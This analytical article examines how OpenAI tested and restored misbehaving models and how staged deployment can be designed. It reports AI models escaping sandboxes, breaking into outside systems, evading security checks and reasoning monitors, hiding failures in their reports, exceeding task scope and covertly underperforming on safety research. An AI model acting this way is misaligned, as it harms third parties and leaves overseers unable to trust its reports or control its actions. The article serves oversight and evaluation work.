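To test the new monitoring, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

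These situations came from real work, and the model had already misbehaved in them, which makes them more relevant than most invented tests. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the replay was hardly a held-out test and provides little evidence about other kinds of failure.

OpenAI did not publish the number of situations or what share of the misaligned actions the safeguards caught. With a small sample, the true catch rate would be very uncertain. If the safeguards caught seven out of eight misaligned actions, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to almost 100%.

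OpenAI also cautions that the model may not repeat the same misaligned action in a replay, because its behaviour varies and the reconstruction is imperfect. For example, if the original model would misbehave in 40% of replays of an incident, it would get through three replays without misbehaving about 22% of the time, even with no repair.

The three examples of missed actions show how much depends on OpenAI's judgement of severity:

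- The model started another coding session with a setting that removed safety checks, although the task didn't require it.
- It explored other machines assigned to its user and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines belonging to other employees, without a good reason.
- It issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out.

These actions did little damage, but in the last two cases this was partly because the attempts failed. OpenAI argues in the same post that a monitor should consider what outcome a sequence of actions is working towards. By that standard, an unexplained attempt to enter colleagues' machines seems more serious than its result suggests. An assessor who rated the actions without knowing how they turned out might have disagreed with OpenAI.

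The most important missing result is how the retrained model behaves without the monitor. Suppose the original model attempted something serious in one session out of 100. If retraining halved that rate and the monitor caught 90% of the remaining attempts, one session in 2,000 would end in a serious failure. The failure rate would be the same if retraining had no effect and the monitor caught 95% of attempts. But if the monitor stopped working, the retrained model would fail in one session out of 200 in the first case and one out of 100 in the second.

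OpenAI could separate the effects of the retraining and the monitor by replaying each incident many times with the original model and the retrained one, each with and without the monitor. The replays could run in an isolated copy of the environment, where an uncaught action would do no harm.

### From incident-derived tests to real use

OpenAI's best evidence that the retraining worked more generally is its report that better scores on the tests built from the incidents led to safer behaviour in use. The new monitoring and user controls could also explain the safer behaviour, or staff may have given the restored model less risky tasks.

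Better monitoring could also hide an improvement, because the new monitor should detect more misconduct than the old safeguards did. If OpenAI recorded less misconduct after the model returned, the true reduction may have been larger than recorded. OpenAI could support its claim by publishing the number of attempted violations per 1,000 hours of work before and after the retraining, including attempts that the monitor stopped.

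Tests based on incidents can also cover only the failures that someone noticed. In both of OpenAI's main examples, the model did little to hide what it had done. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that models may also escape their sandboxes for other reasons without anyone discovering it.

OpenAI correctly concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, but this only partly explains why it missed these failures. A developer that trains a model to persist for hours could expect it to persist against a security restriction too. According to Mowshowitz, some readers of the post asked which part of the behaviour had been unexpected. A developer could test for such persistence by giving the model a difficult task, a forbidden shortcut and plenty of time. Longer tests would still have been incomplete, but they might well have revealed these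 failures before staff began using the model.

### Restored access and later outside checks

OpenAI restored only limited internal access and continued to monitor the model. Several weeks later, it reported that it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It did not disclose how long the pause had lasted, how many people were using the model or how many sessions they had run. If 100 employees had each run one long session a week for four weeks, they would have run 400 sessions. Even if none of those had a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be about one in 130 sessions.

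That calculation also assumes that OpenAI would have noticed every serious failure, but it sometimes took weeks to notice one. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing its models' activity. The report does not identify the model, which may not have been the long-running one. Still, OpenAI did not know about the incident when it published its July post, so several weeks without an observed failure is weak evidence that none occurred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity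 by its agents.

Reports from employees offer one way to estimate what a monitor misses. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. If employees had reported 30 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar cases the monitor missed would be about 10%. But employees tend to report misconduct that is easy to see, which a monitor is also likely to catch.

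OpenAI did not report any outside check of the long-running model's repair, although METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already examined the company's internal models that year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A similar arrangement could have allowed METR to repeat OpenAI's replays or rate the missed actions.

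METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's wider internal monitoring soon after the post. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August to assess the system as it had existed up to 21 July. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported in October that they had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions from monitoring. They also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring.

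The long-running model may have had better coverage than other agents, and the reports do not describe any agent using these weaknesses. But gaps in coverage can matter more than the quality of the monitor. A monitor that examines 85% of all activity and catches 95% of the violations there catches about 81% of violations overall, if violations are equally common in the unexamined activity. OpenAI's replay could not reveal such a gap because the new safeguards were active in every replayed situation.

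OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information.

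In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining several claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's conclusion about subversion will depend partly on how it defines the term, since the long-running model knowingly evaded a security check but also told its user.

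### The case against bringing the model back

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account. He quotes an OpenAI employee, roon, who considered it a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though this hurt its own research. But Mowshowitz argues that a developer that repeatedly patches the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb", and that a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions should, with rare exceptions, lose access permanently, as a person would. He accepts monitoring as an additional defence but not as a lasting solution, because later models will be better at evading it.

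Retiring the model would not have solved the underlying problem either. OpenAI would probably have trained its successor with similar methods, and the successor might have learned the same persistence. Studying the failures could help OpenAI change those methods, provided it looks for the cause as well as improving the monitor. The memory training was an attempt to do this, but OpenAI has not published enough evidence to show how much that training reduced the model's tendency to evade restrictions.

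The available evidence was much better suited to deciding on limited internal access than on public release, and OpenAI restored only limited internal access. Staff could watch the sessions, and the monitor could pause them. But the original access was also limited and monitored, and the model still published its work, because the limits on who could use it did not restrict what it could reach.

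## GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, GPT-6.2 Astra released

OpenAI gave its long-running model back only to its own staff. In September 2026 it was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, to the public. It withheld that update and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Shortly before that release, SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, found a fault in an early version. OpenAI made a repair and SecureBio ran the test again, so an outside organisation measured the model both before and after the repair.

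### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled the second release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (The Korea Times) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and sometimes acted without the user's permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

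In a fuller statement in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain describes a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when the work becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than before. Rewarding a model for getting past obstacles may also teach it to get past those put there on purpose, as seems to have happened with the long-running model.

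Suppose the online shop's payment system rejects a refund. A lazy assistant stops at the first error message, while an overeager one finds the manager's login and issues the refund from her account. Retraining the assistant not to overstep could make it lazy again, so the shop would have to test for both faults. Dishonest reports make overstepping harder to correct. If the assistant tells the customer and the shop only that the refund went through, and not that it used the manager's account, nobody will know to reverse the payment and change the password.

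OpenAI found both faults before the model reached any customer. Withholding a model from the public still leaves some risk, since the long-running model had published its work on GitHub while only OpenAI's staff were using it. ITPro reported that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

### What OpenAI released in November

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Less than a week later it began offering another version of GPT-6.2 to paying ChatGPT users but not yet to free ones, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

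It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a retrained GPT-6.1 Astra or a separate model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls it a new version of Astra, which fits either possibility. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares it with GPT-6 Astra and reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. The numbering doesn't help much, because OpenAI also used 6.1 for two other models, Sol and Terra. OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Terra's test results on 26 October as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card.

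The timing doesn't settle the question either. SecureBio received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, four weeks after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI might have trained GPT-6.1 Astra further in those weeks, or it might already have been working on another model.

What GPT-6.2 Astra's test results can show depends on whether OpenAI retrained GPT-6.1 Astra or trained the new model separately. If it retrained GPT-6.1 Astra, comparing the two would show how well the repair worked. A comparison with a separately trained model would show which one behaves better, but little about how to repair a model that oversteps. Either way, the most informative test would be to give both models the tasks that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed and publish both scores. OpenAI emphasises the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which can't show how much of GPT-6.1 Astra's misconduct remains.

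### Omitted obstacles and the blocker deception test

OpenAI's safety summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his commentary on the release, says that both 6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the model already in service, on most alignment tests, particularly those involving long tasks with tools. However, they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Honest reporting was one of the two standards that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet.

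OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on a test called Blocker Deception. Programmers use "blocker" for anything that stops them from finishing a task, such as a missing password or a broken tool. The name suggests that the test checks whether a model tells the user when it meets a blocker. The shop could build a similar test by asking its assistant to process forty returns and making the payment system reject three of them. The assistant would pass if it reported thirty-seven refunds and three failures, and fail if it reported forty refunds. A test that scores only completed work would miss the false report, because the assistant would have issued thirty-seven refunds in either case.

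*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 October, already includes this test, so OpenAI did not create it for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra has a test called Coding Deception in the corresponding place. If OpenAI replaced that test instead of renaming it, GPT-6 Astra's September score is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's.

The size of the decline also matters. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests show GPT-6.2 Astra to be twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline leaves out the model used for comparison. A doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, and a business would respond very differently to each.

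The harm depends on how often the model fails. Suppose an older model fails 20 tasks out of 100 and hides one failure in ten, while a newer model fails 10 and hides one in five. The user of either model gets two false reports of success. GPT-6.2 Astra outperforms its predecessor on several tests, so its users might not encounter more hidden failures overall. But people tend to check a model's work less as it becomes more reliable, so the remaining failures could go unnoticed for longer.

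GPT-6 Astra is not a very reassuring standard of honesty, because it had the opposite fault. OpenAI's researchers noticed that it sometimes reported blockers that did not exist or that it had caused itself when it worked on AI safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that it completed about 10% of the hidden requirements in the tasks described as safety research and about 16% in the others. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly.

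A test that counts only unreported obstacles would not penalize a model for inventing them. If OpenAI retrains GPT-6.2 Astra to report obstacles more often, its tests should also include tasks with no obstacles, to check that the model reports none.

### Staying within scope

GPT-6.1 Astra's other fault was acting beyond its authority. OpenAI reports results for the 6.2 models that are close to GPT-6 Astra's, so GPT-6 Astra's record indicates what to expect from them. However, two tests of GPT-6 Astra had opposite results.

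OpenAI based the first of these tests, which measures whether a model stays within its authorised scope, on an incident in July 2026. Its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested the safeguards used in its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond its scope in 48% of cases in the scope test, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

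The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the second test. It gave models hacking tasks in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked third parties outside the task. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on a third party's software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra invented identities and tried to get malicious code into other people's projects.

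GPT-6 Astra therefore looked much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test its developer derived from a known incident, but much worse on a test designed by someone else. The two tests set up different situations, so both results may be correct. The British researchers found that GPT-6 Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and exceeded them anyway. It did this much less often when they told it that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, an instruction few customers would think to add to a request.

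OpenAI partly acknowledged this problem on 9 September, when it added to the GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI's statement that the two models perform similarly rests mainly on its own tests, and a result from another source can be very different, as the 29.2% was.

### OpenAI's case for release and Mowshowitz's criticism

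OpenAI added safeguards beyond the alignment tests. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, it rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. The model is also the first OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, which broadly means it can speed up AI research. OpenAI therefore expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and testing. It planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. When tests showed that the 6.2 models were easier to trick into giving harmful help, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

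Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for publishing its bad results but doubts that these measures would be enough in the cases that matter most. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and people to give the models more demanding tasks. He therefore reads similar scores from older and newer models as a sign that developers are falling behind.

His argument depends largely on evaluation awareness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, which Transformer had already described as remarkably aware of being evaluated. Suppose the older model recognised half of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, but misbehaved in 10% of the rest. Its overall rate would be 5%. If the newer model recognised three-quarters of its tests and misbehaved in 20% of the rest, its rate would also be 5%, even though it misbehaved twice as often when it believed the situation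 was real.

These figures are invented, and OpenAI's finding could have a milder explanation. The new model may write down its suspicions more often than its predecessor did, without having more of them. OpenAI would still need to rule out the worse explanation before treating similar scores as evidence of similar behaviour.

The result for omitted obstacles is less open to this doubt. Models usually behave better when they recognise a test, so greater awareness is unlikely to explain why GPT-6.2 Astra did worse. The decline in honesty is therefore one of the more credible findings about the model, while the unchanged scores need more support.

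OpenAI also found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz sees no plan to fix this and expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters. He accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI is relying more heavily on monitoring for this release, even though the model is better at evading one form of it.

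Mowshowitz also suggests, with less support, that the model sensed it was being evaluated on biology and was therefore less inclined to do well. He leaves open whether it did so consciously. SecureBio found some scores higher than GPT-6 Astra's and others lower, and two experts judged the model's ideas about biological threats weak overall, but another outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. A model that recognised tests and held back might produce these mixed results, but so might an ordinary update that improved some abilities and weakened others. Mowshowitz presents his explanation as the best fit to the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly.

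The way developers use these models strengthens his case. In the passages he quotes, OpenAI warns that a model could corrupt research by giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and that the damage could spread to the safety measures for later models. GPT-6.2 Astra is capable enough to help with such research, and it leaves known obstacles out of its reports more often than its predecessor did. These omissions can cause harm even if the model has no hidden aim. If a developer asks it to run 500 safety tests on a repaired system and it doesn't mention that 60 of them crashed, the developer may release the system based on only 440 tests.

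### SecureBio's test before and after a repair

SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help that the model should refuse. The model may refuse a request, or outer filters may block the exchange. SecureBio ran the benchmark with the filters on and off. The results below come from its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

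| Variant | Outer biology filters | Requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models before release | Off | 100% |
| Early GPT-6.2 Astra | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated GPT-6.2 Astra | Off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with production safeguards | On | 100% throughout |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's own biology safeguards removed as well | Off | 0% |

SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the public release followed on 17 November.

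The first result was a serious regression, since earlier models had refused every request on this benchmark without help from the filters. Anyone who tested only the finished product would have missed the regression, because the filters blocked every request throughout. The online shop had to test its repaired assistant with the filter off for the same reason.

The model's own refusals matter because attackers may find ways past the filters, and OpenAI may turn the filters off for approved researchers. If the filters missed 100 of 10,000 such requests, the early variant would help with about 98 of them, while a model that refuses 99% of requests by itself would help with one. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since wording that gets past the filters may also get past the model.

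#### What the second score proves

The rise from 2.1% to 100% is far too large to be chance, so OpenAI clearly changed how the model handles these requests. It is much harder to tell how far the change extends. SecureBio reports the 100% on the benchmark where it had found the fault, so the second run was an incident-derived test. A model with a narrow repair would probably pass it as easily as one with a general repair, as with the shop's twenty refund questions.

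SecureBio's independence kept OpenAI from choosing the test methods or deciding which results to count. But an outside tester that reports a fault in detail still tells the developer what to repair. Even if OpenAI never saw the individual requests, it knew what kind had failed and could concentrate on that kind.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the benchmark has fewer requests. One refusal in 48 requests would be 2.1%. If the benchmark had only 48 requests, a perfect score on the second run would leave a 95% upper limit of about 6% on the updated variant's failure rate. With 480 requests, the limit would be about 0.6%. Both limits assume that the benchmark is a random sample of what people trying to misuse the model would ask.

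Fresh requests would provide better evidence. SecureBio could write a new set on other subjects that the model should refuse, and spread some of the old requests over a long conversation. OpenAI has used a similar combination to test whether its models can be tricked. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes rerunning tricks that had worked on earlier models and then attacking the new model with the company's latest automated methods. Using both shows whether the model has relapsed and whether its protection extends beyond the old tricks.

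SecureBio's wider assessment included some of the tests a repaired model needs. Its virology experts questioned the variants by hand, so they could follow up evasive answers as a real user would. It also used BioTIER, a benchmark that measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers harmless ones. Both measurements are necessary because a model that refuses too much would also score 100% on the first benchmark. Geekweek reports that the GPT-6.2 version for ChatGPT refused legitimate requests slightly more often in difficult tests, although this may be unrelated to the repair.

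A refusal rate can also hide differences between answers. In some cases the early variant replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and helped with the rest. The benchmark counts this as a failure to refuse, the same as helping with the whole request. SecureBio judged that the substitution could reduce the direct risk, but that a user might apply the same help to the dangerous version.

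#### Whether OpenAI retrained the model

SecureBio describes its variants as having the same underlying checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) with different safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI may have repaired the fault without retraining. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company could make the model refuse more kinds of request for users it considered high-risk. A control like that could take a model from refusing almost nothing on the benchmark to refusing everything within a week, without changing its weights.

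If OpenAI added a control without changing the model's weights, the repair is more like new standing instructions than retraining, and it works only while the control is active. OpenAI would need to check the setting on every route to the model, including ChatGPT, the API, other companies' products and the versions for approved researchers. If OpenAI did change the weights, it would need to retest everything else the model does. SecureBio's second score does not show which kind of repair OpenAI made.

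### The training pause in September

Around the time it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models for a separate reason. On 20 September (2 September in some wire reports), one of its models exploited a flaw in the network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. The Korea Times reported that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra and that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had fixed the problem. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had resumed training by 17 November, after cutting off the models' internet access.

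OpenAI repaired the containment and did not change the model. Engineers can test such a repair more directly than a change in a model's behaviour. They can list the network's connections, try to send data through each one, and confirm that nothing gets out. The result doesn't depend on whether a model recognises the test or cooperates with it. The repair also protects against future models.

If engineers had closed only the flaw that the model used, a later model might have found another way out through the same network. Cutting off internet access removes many possible routes at once, including undiscovered ones. A model might still reach the outside through another machine that has internet access, so engineers also need to test the surrounding systems.

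The model remains as inclined as before to look for a way out. OpenAI can accept this during training, where it controls the network, but network controls could not have made GPT-6.1 Astra fit for release. Customers give such a model access to their email, files and accounts because the work requires it, so whether it stays within its authority depends much more on the model itself.

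## How a staged return can be designed

A developer can't learn from tests alone how a repaired model will behave once customers give it access to their email and accounts. A staged return lets the developer learn the rest from real use while limiting the harm the model can do.

### From old probes to wider release

The table gives one possible order. In the first four stages, going back means more retraining. In the last three, it means rolling back to an earlier version or giving the work to people.

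| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who bears the harm of a failure | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probes | The original failure, and regressions on listed tasks | Everything outside the list | Nobody | The failure recurs, or too many old answers get worse |
| Fresh held-out tests | Whether the repair extends to related topics | Topics nobody thought of, and behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test | Nobody | A failure similar to the original |
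| Replay | Failures in real past situations | New uses, and people's reactions to the new replies | Nobody, if the tools are isolated | A failure rate close to the faulty version's |
| Shadow running | Failures on today's inputs | The effects of the model's own replies and actions | Nobody directly | Drafts that would have caused harm |
| Supervised internal use | Failures during long, real tasks | What strangers and attackers try | Staff, and any outsiders the model can reach | An attempt to get around a limit, even if it fails |
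| Canary release | Failures with real users | Rare or delayed failures, and those that need a large number of users | The chosen users and people they deal with | One severe failure, or more minor ones than the limit allows |
| Wider release | Rare failures, and those that appear only at scale | Failures that nobody notices | All users and the people they deal with | The same limits as for the canary release |

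A staged return starts with the old probes because they take few resources to run and can expose a bad repair within minutes. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically retrains small language models after failures. The system accepts a new version only if that version passes tests based on the failures and gets at most two previously correct answers wrong on a separate set. The limit is a number rather than a percentage because a percentage would allow more regressions on a longer test. On simulated service records, simple retraining without such safeguards reduced performance by up to 43 points.

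If the model fails the fresh held-out tests, the developer will probably use the results to guide the next repair. Those tests then count as old probes, so the next version needs new ones.

Replay can test safeguards as well as models. To test its new monitoring, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The unauthorised internet access during training in September was a better test because it was a new incident, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes.

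Internal use can still harm outsiders. In Transformer's article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares failures during internal use to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Supervision can also hide a fault if a person steps in before the repaired part of the system has to act, as could have happened with Cruise's safety drivers. The online shop's staff should therefore record what the assistant was about to do when they stopped it.

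For the canary release, the shop should choose customers at random, since volunteers may be more patient or technically skilled than most. Each customer should keep the same version throughout, so that nobody starts a dispute with one version and finishes it with another.

A stage can also increase what a model may do instead of how many people use it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. The shop might let its assistant read orders, then prepare refunds for approval, then issue refunds of up to £20. If it increases permissions and customer numbers at different times,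 it will more easily find the cause of a new failure. It also needs a way to reverse the assistant's actions, because a rollback doesn't recover money already paid out.

### Why shadow running works poorly for agents

Shadow running works well for single answers but less well for agents, because an agent's actions change the situation it faces next. Suppose a parcel goes missing. The old assistant asks the courier to trace it, while the new one would have sent a replacement. The courier then answers a question that the new assistant never asked, and the stock records show no replacement. If the shop gives the new assistant these records, it can judge only the assistant's next action, starting from a situation the old assistant created. If the shop lets the new assistant continue along its own path, the courier's reply has to be simulated.

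The old and new assistants soon take different paths, even when they are very similar. If they choose the same action 98% of the time, they have only a 36% chance of still being on the same path after 50 actions. Returning the new assistant to the old one's path after each action would hide failures that build up over several steps, such as a gradual attempt to get around a spending limit.

The shop could instead run the new assistant on an isolated copy of its systems, although simulated customers and couriers may not behave like real ones. Or staff could approve each action before it takes effect. This is supervised use, so approving the wrong action can do real harm.

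### How much exposure a stage needs

Suppose a repaired model still fails once in every 100,000 requests, and each request is independent. The table shows how likely the developer is to notice at least one failure in stages of different sizes.

| Requests in the stage | Expected failures | Chance of noticing one if monitoring catches every failure | Chance if it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
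| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 78% |
| 600,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

If a model fails once in 100,000 requests, a stage of 10,000 would usually end without a failure, so it provides little evidence about the fault. A stage of 300,000 would probably reveal the fault, but the developer would expect three failures if it ran the stage to the end. The expected number is about the same for any rare fault when the stage is long enough to give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the model failed once in 1,000 requests, the developer would need only 3,000 requests for that chance, and would again expect three failures.

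Three failures may be acceptable if they are wrong answers about a warranty, but not if they help someone to make a poison.

Better monitoring lets the developer find a fault after fewer failures. If the monitor catches only half of the failures, the developer needs 600,000 requests to have the same 95% chance of catching at least one, and should expect six failures along the way. Rolling back at the first noticed failure prevents some of these, provided the developer notices it quickly. If the stage handles 100,000 requests a day and complaints take two weeks to arrive, about 14 more failures will happen in the meantime. A stage should therefore last longer than complaints normally take to arrive, even if it reaches the required number of requests sooner.

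A small share of a large service's traffic can provide enough requests to reveal a rare fault. If a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, a 1% canary release would handle 300,000 in three days. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 would cause about three failures in that time, and about 100 a day after full release.

### Repeated looks at the results

A developer should watch the results throughout a stage so that it can stop a bad version quickly, but the usual statistical limits assume a single check at a time chosen in advance. Suppose the shop will advance its assistant after 1,000 conversations without a failure, and the assistant's true failure rate is 0.3%. The assistant has about a 5% chance of passing on one attempt. If the shop restarts the count after each failure and allows ten attempts, that chance rises to about 40%.

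Checking the results repeatedly can also cause false alarms. If the shop compares two equally good versions after each of ten equal batches, using the usual 5% threshold every time, it has about a 19% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist at least once.

A sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the results. In a well-known version that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, the developer chooses one failure rate it would accept and another it wouldn't, then updates the odds between them after every result. Suppose the shop would accept 0.1% but not 0.4%. It starts with even odds. Each failure multiplies the odds of the worse rate by four, and each clean conversation reduces them by about 0.3%. The shop rolls the assistant back if the odds reach 19 to 1 in favor of the worse rate, and advances it if they reach 19 to 1 in favor of the better one. This limits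 the chance of rolling back an assistant with the acceptable rate, or advancing one with the unacceptable rate, to about 5% each.

The assistant would advance after about 980 conversations without a failure, and each failure would add about 460 to that number. Three failures in the first 400 conversations, or four in the first 870, would trigger a rollback. These limits work only if the shop decides in advance what counts as a failure, so that it can't later dismiss an awkward case as untypical.

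### How a clean stage supports a longer one

Aircraft pose a similar problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that about 1,000 test flights can't show that an aircraft type will complete tens of millions of flights safely. But those test flights may justify six months of service with a small fleet, and six safe months can then justify a longer period with more aircraft.

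In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how much longer each period of operation can be than the last, using self-driving vehicles as their example. In the simplest version of their method, the assessor only has to estimate the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. If there is a fault, they assume it has the failure rate that would make the next period riskiest. This rate lies between the extremes, because a fault that caused frequent accidents would probably have appeared already, and one that caused them extremely rarely would add little risk.

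Suppose an assessor is 92% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, and it completes 1,000 tasks without an accident. The worst case for the next 5,000 tasks is a fault that had a 69% chance of causing no accident in the first 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the accident-free record reduces the probability of such a fault from 8% to 5.7%. The fault would have about an 84% chance of causing an accident during the next 5,000 tasks, so the overall risk of an accident is 84% of 5.7%, or 4.8%.

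The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that no accident will happen in a next period five times as long as the clean record. For example, a clean record of 1,000 tasks supports another 5,000. If those also go well, the record is 6,000 tasks long and supports another 30,000. An assessor who was initially only 82% sure could justify a next period as long as the record, and one who was 50% sure could justify a period a fifth as long as the record.

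A growing service uses up this allowance faster. If a company adds vehicles at a constant rate, its fleet needs only 1.45 times (√6 − 1) as long as the service has already run to do another five times the driving it has done so far. A sudden increase in vehicle production shortens that period further.

The method has four main assumptions, all of which cause difficulty for a retrained language model:

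- **The system may have no dangerous fault.** This is hardly plausible for a model that answers anything people ask. Bishop and colleagues allow a tiny failure rate instead, but only while it adds little risk. A rate of one in a million adds about 1% over 10,000 requests and about 26% over 300,000, so the method can support the early stages better than a full release.
- **The system stays the same.** If the developer retrains the model between stages, it can keep the old record only by showing that the new version is no less safe. The paper warns that repairs to machine learning systems may make the failure rate rise and fall without any lasting improvement.
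- **Future inputs resemble past ones.** A record from staff or volunteers may not apply to the public.
- **No accident has happened.** A single accident removes all the confidence that the record had provided, and the method doesn't show how to regain it.

Later research tries to relax the assumption about inputs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor is 90% sure that a new setting is no harder for the system than the old one. With only 200 clean runs in the new setting, the assessor's confidence in the system is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, and further runs there would add very little. A staged return usually exposes a model to harder inputs at each step, so a developer may struggle to justify being even 90% sure that the new setting is no harder.

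### OpenAI's three stages

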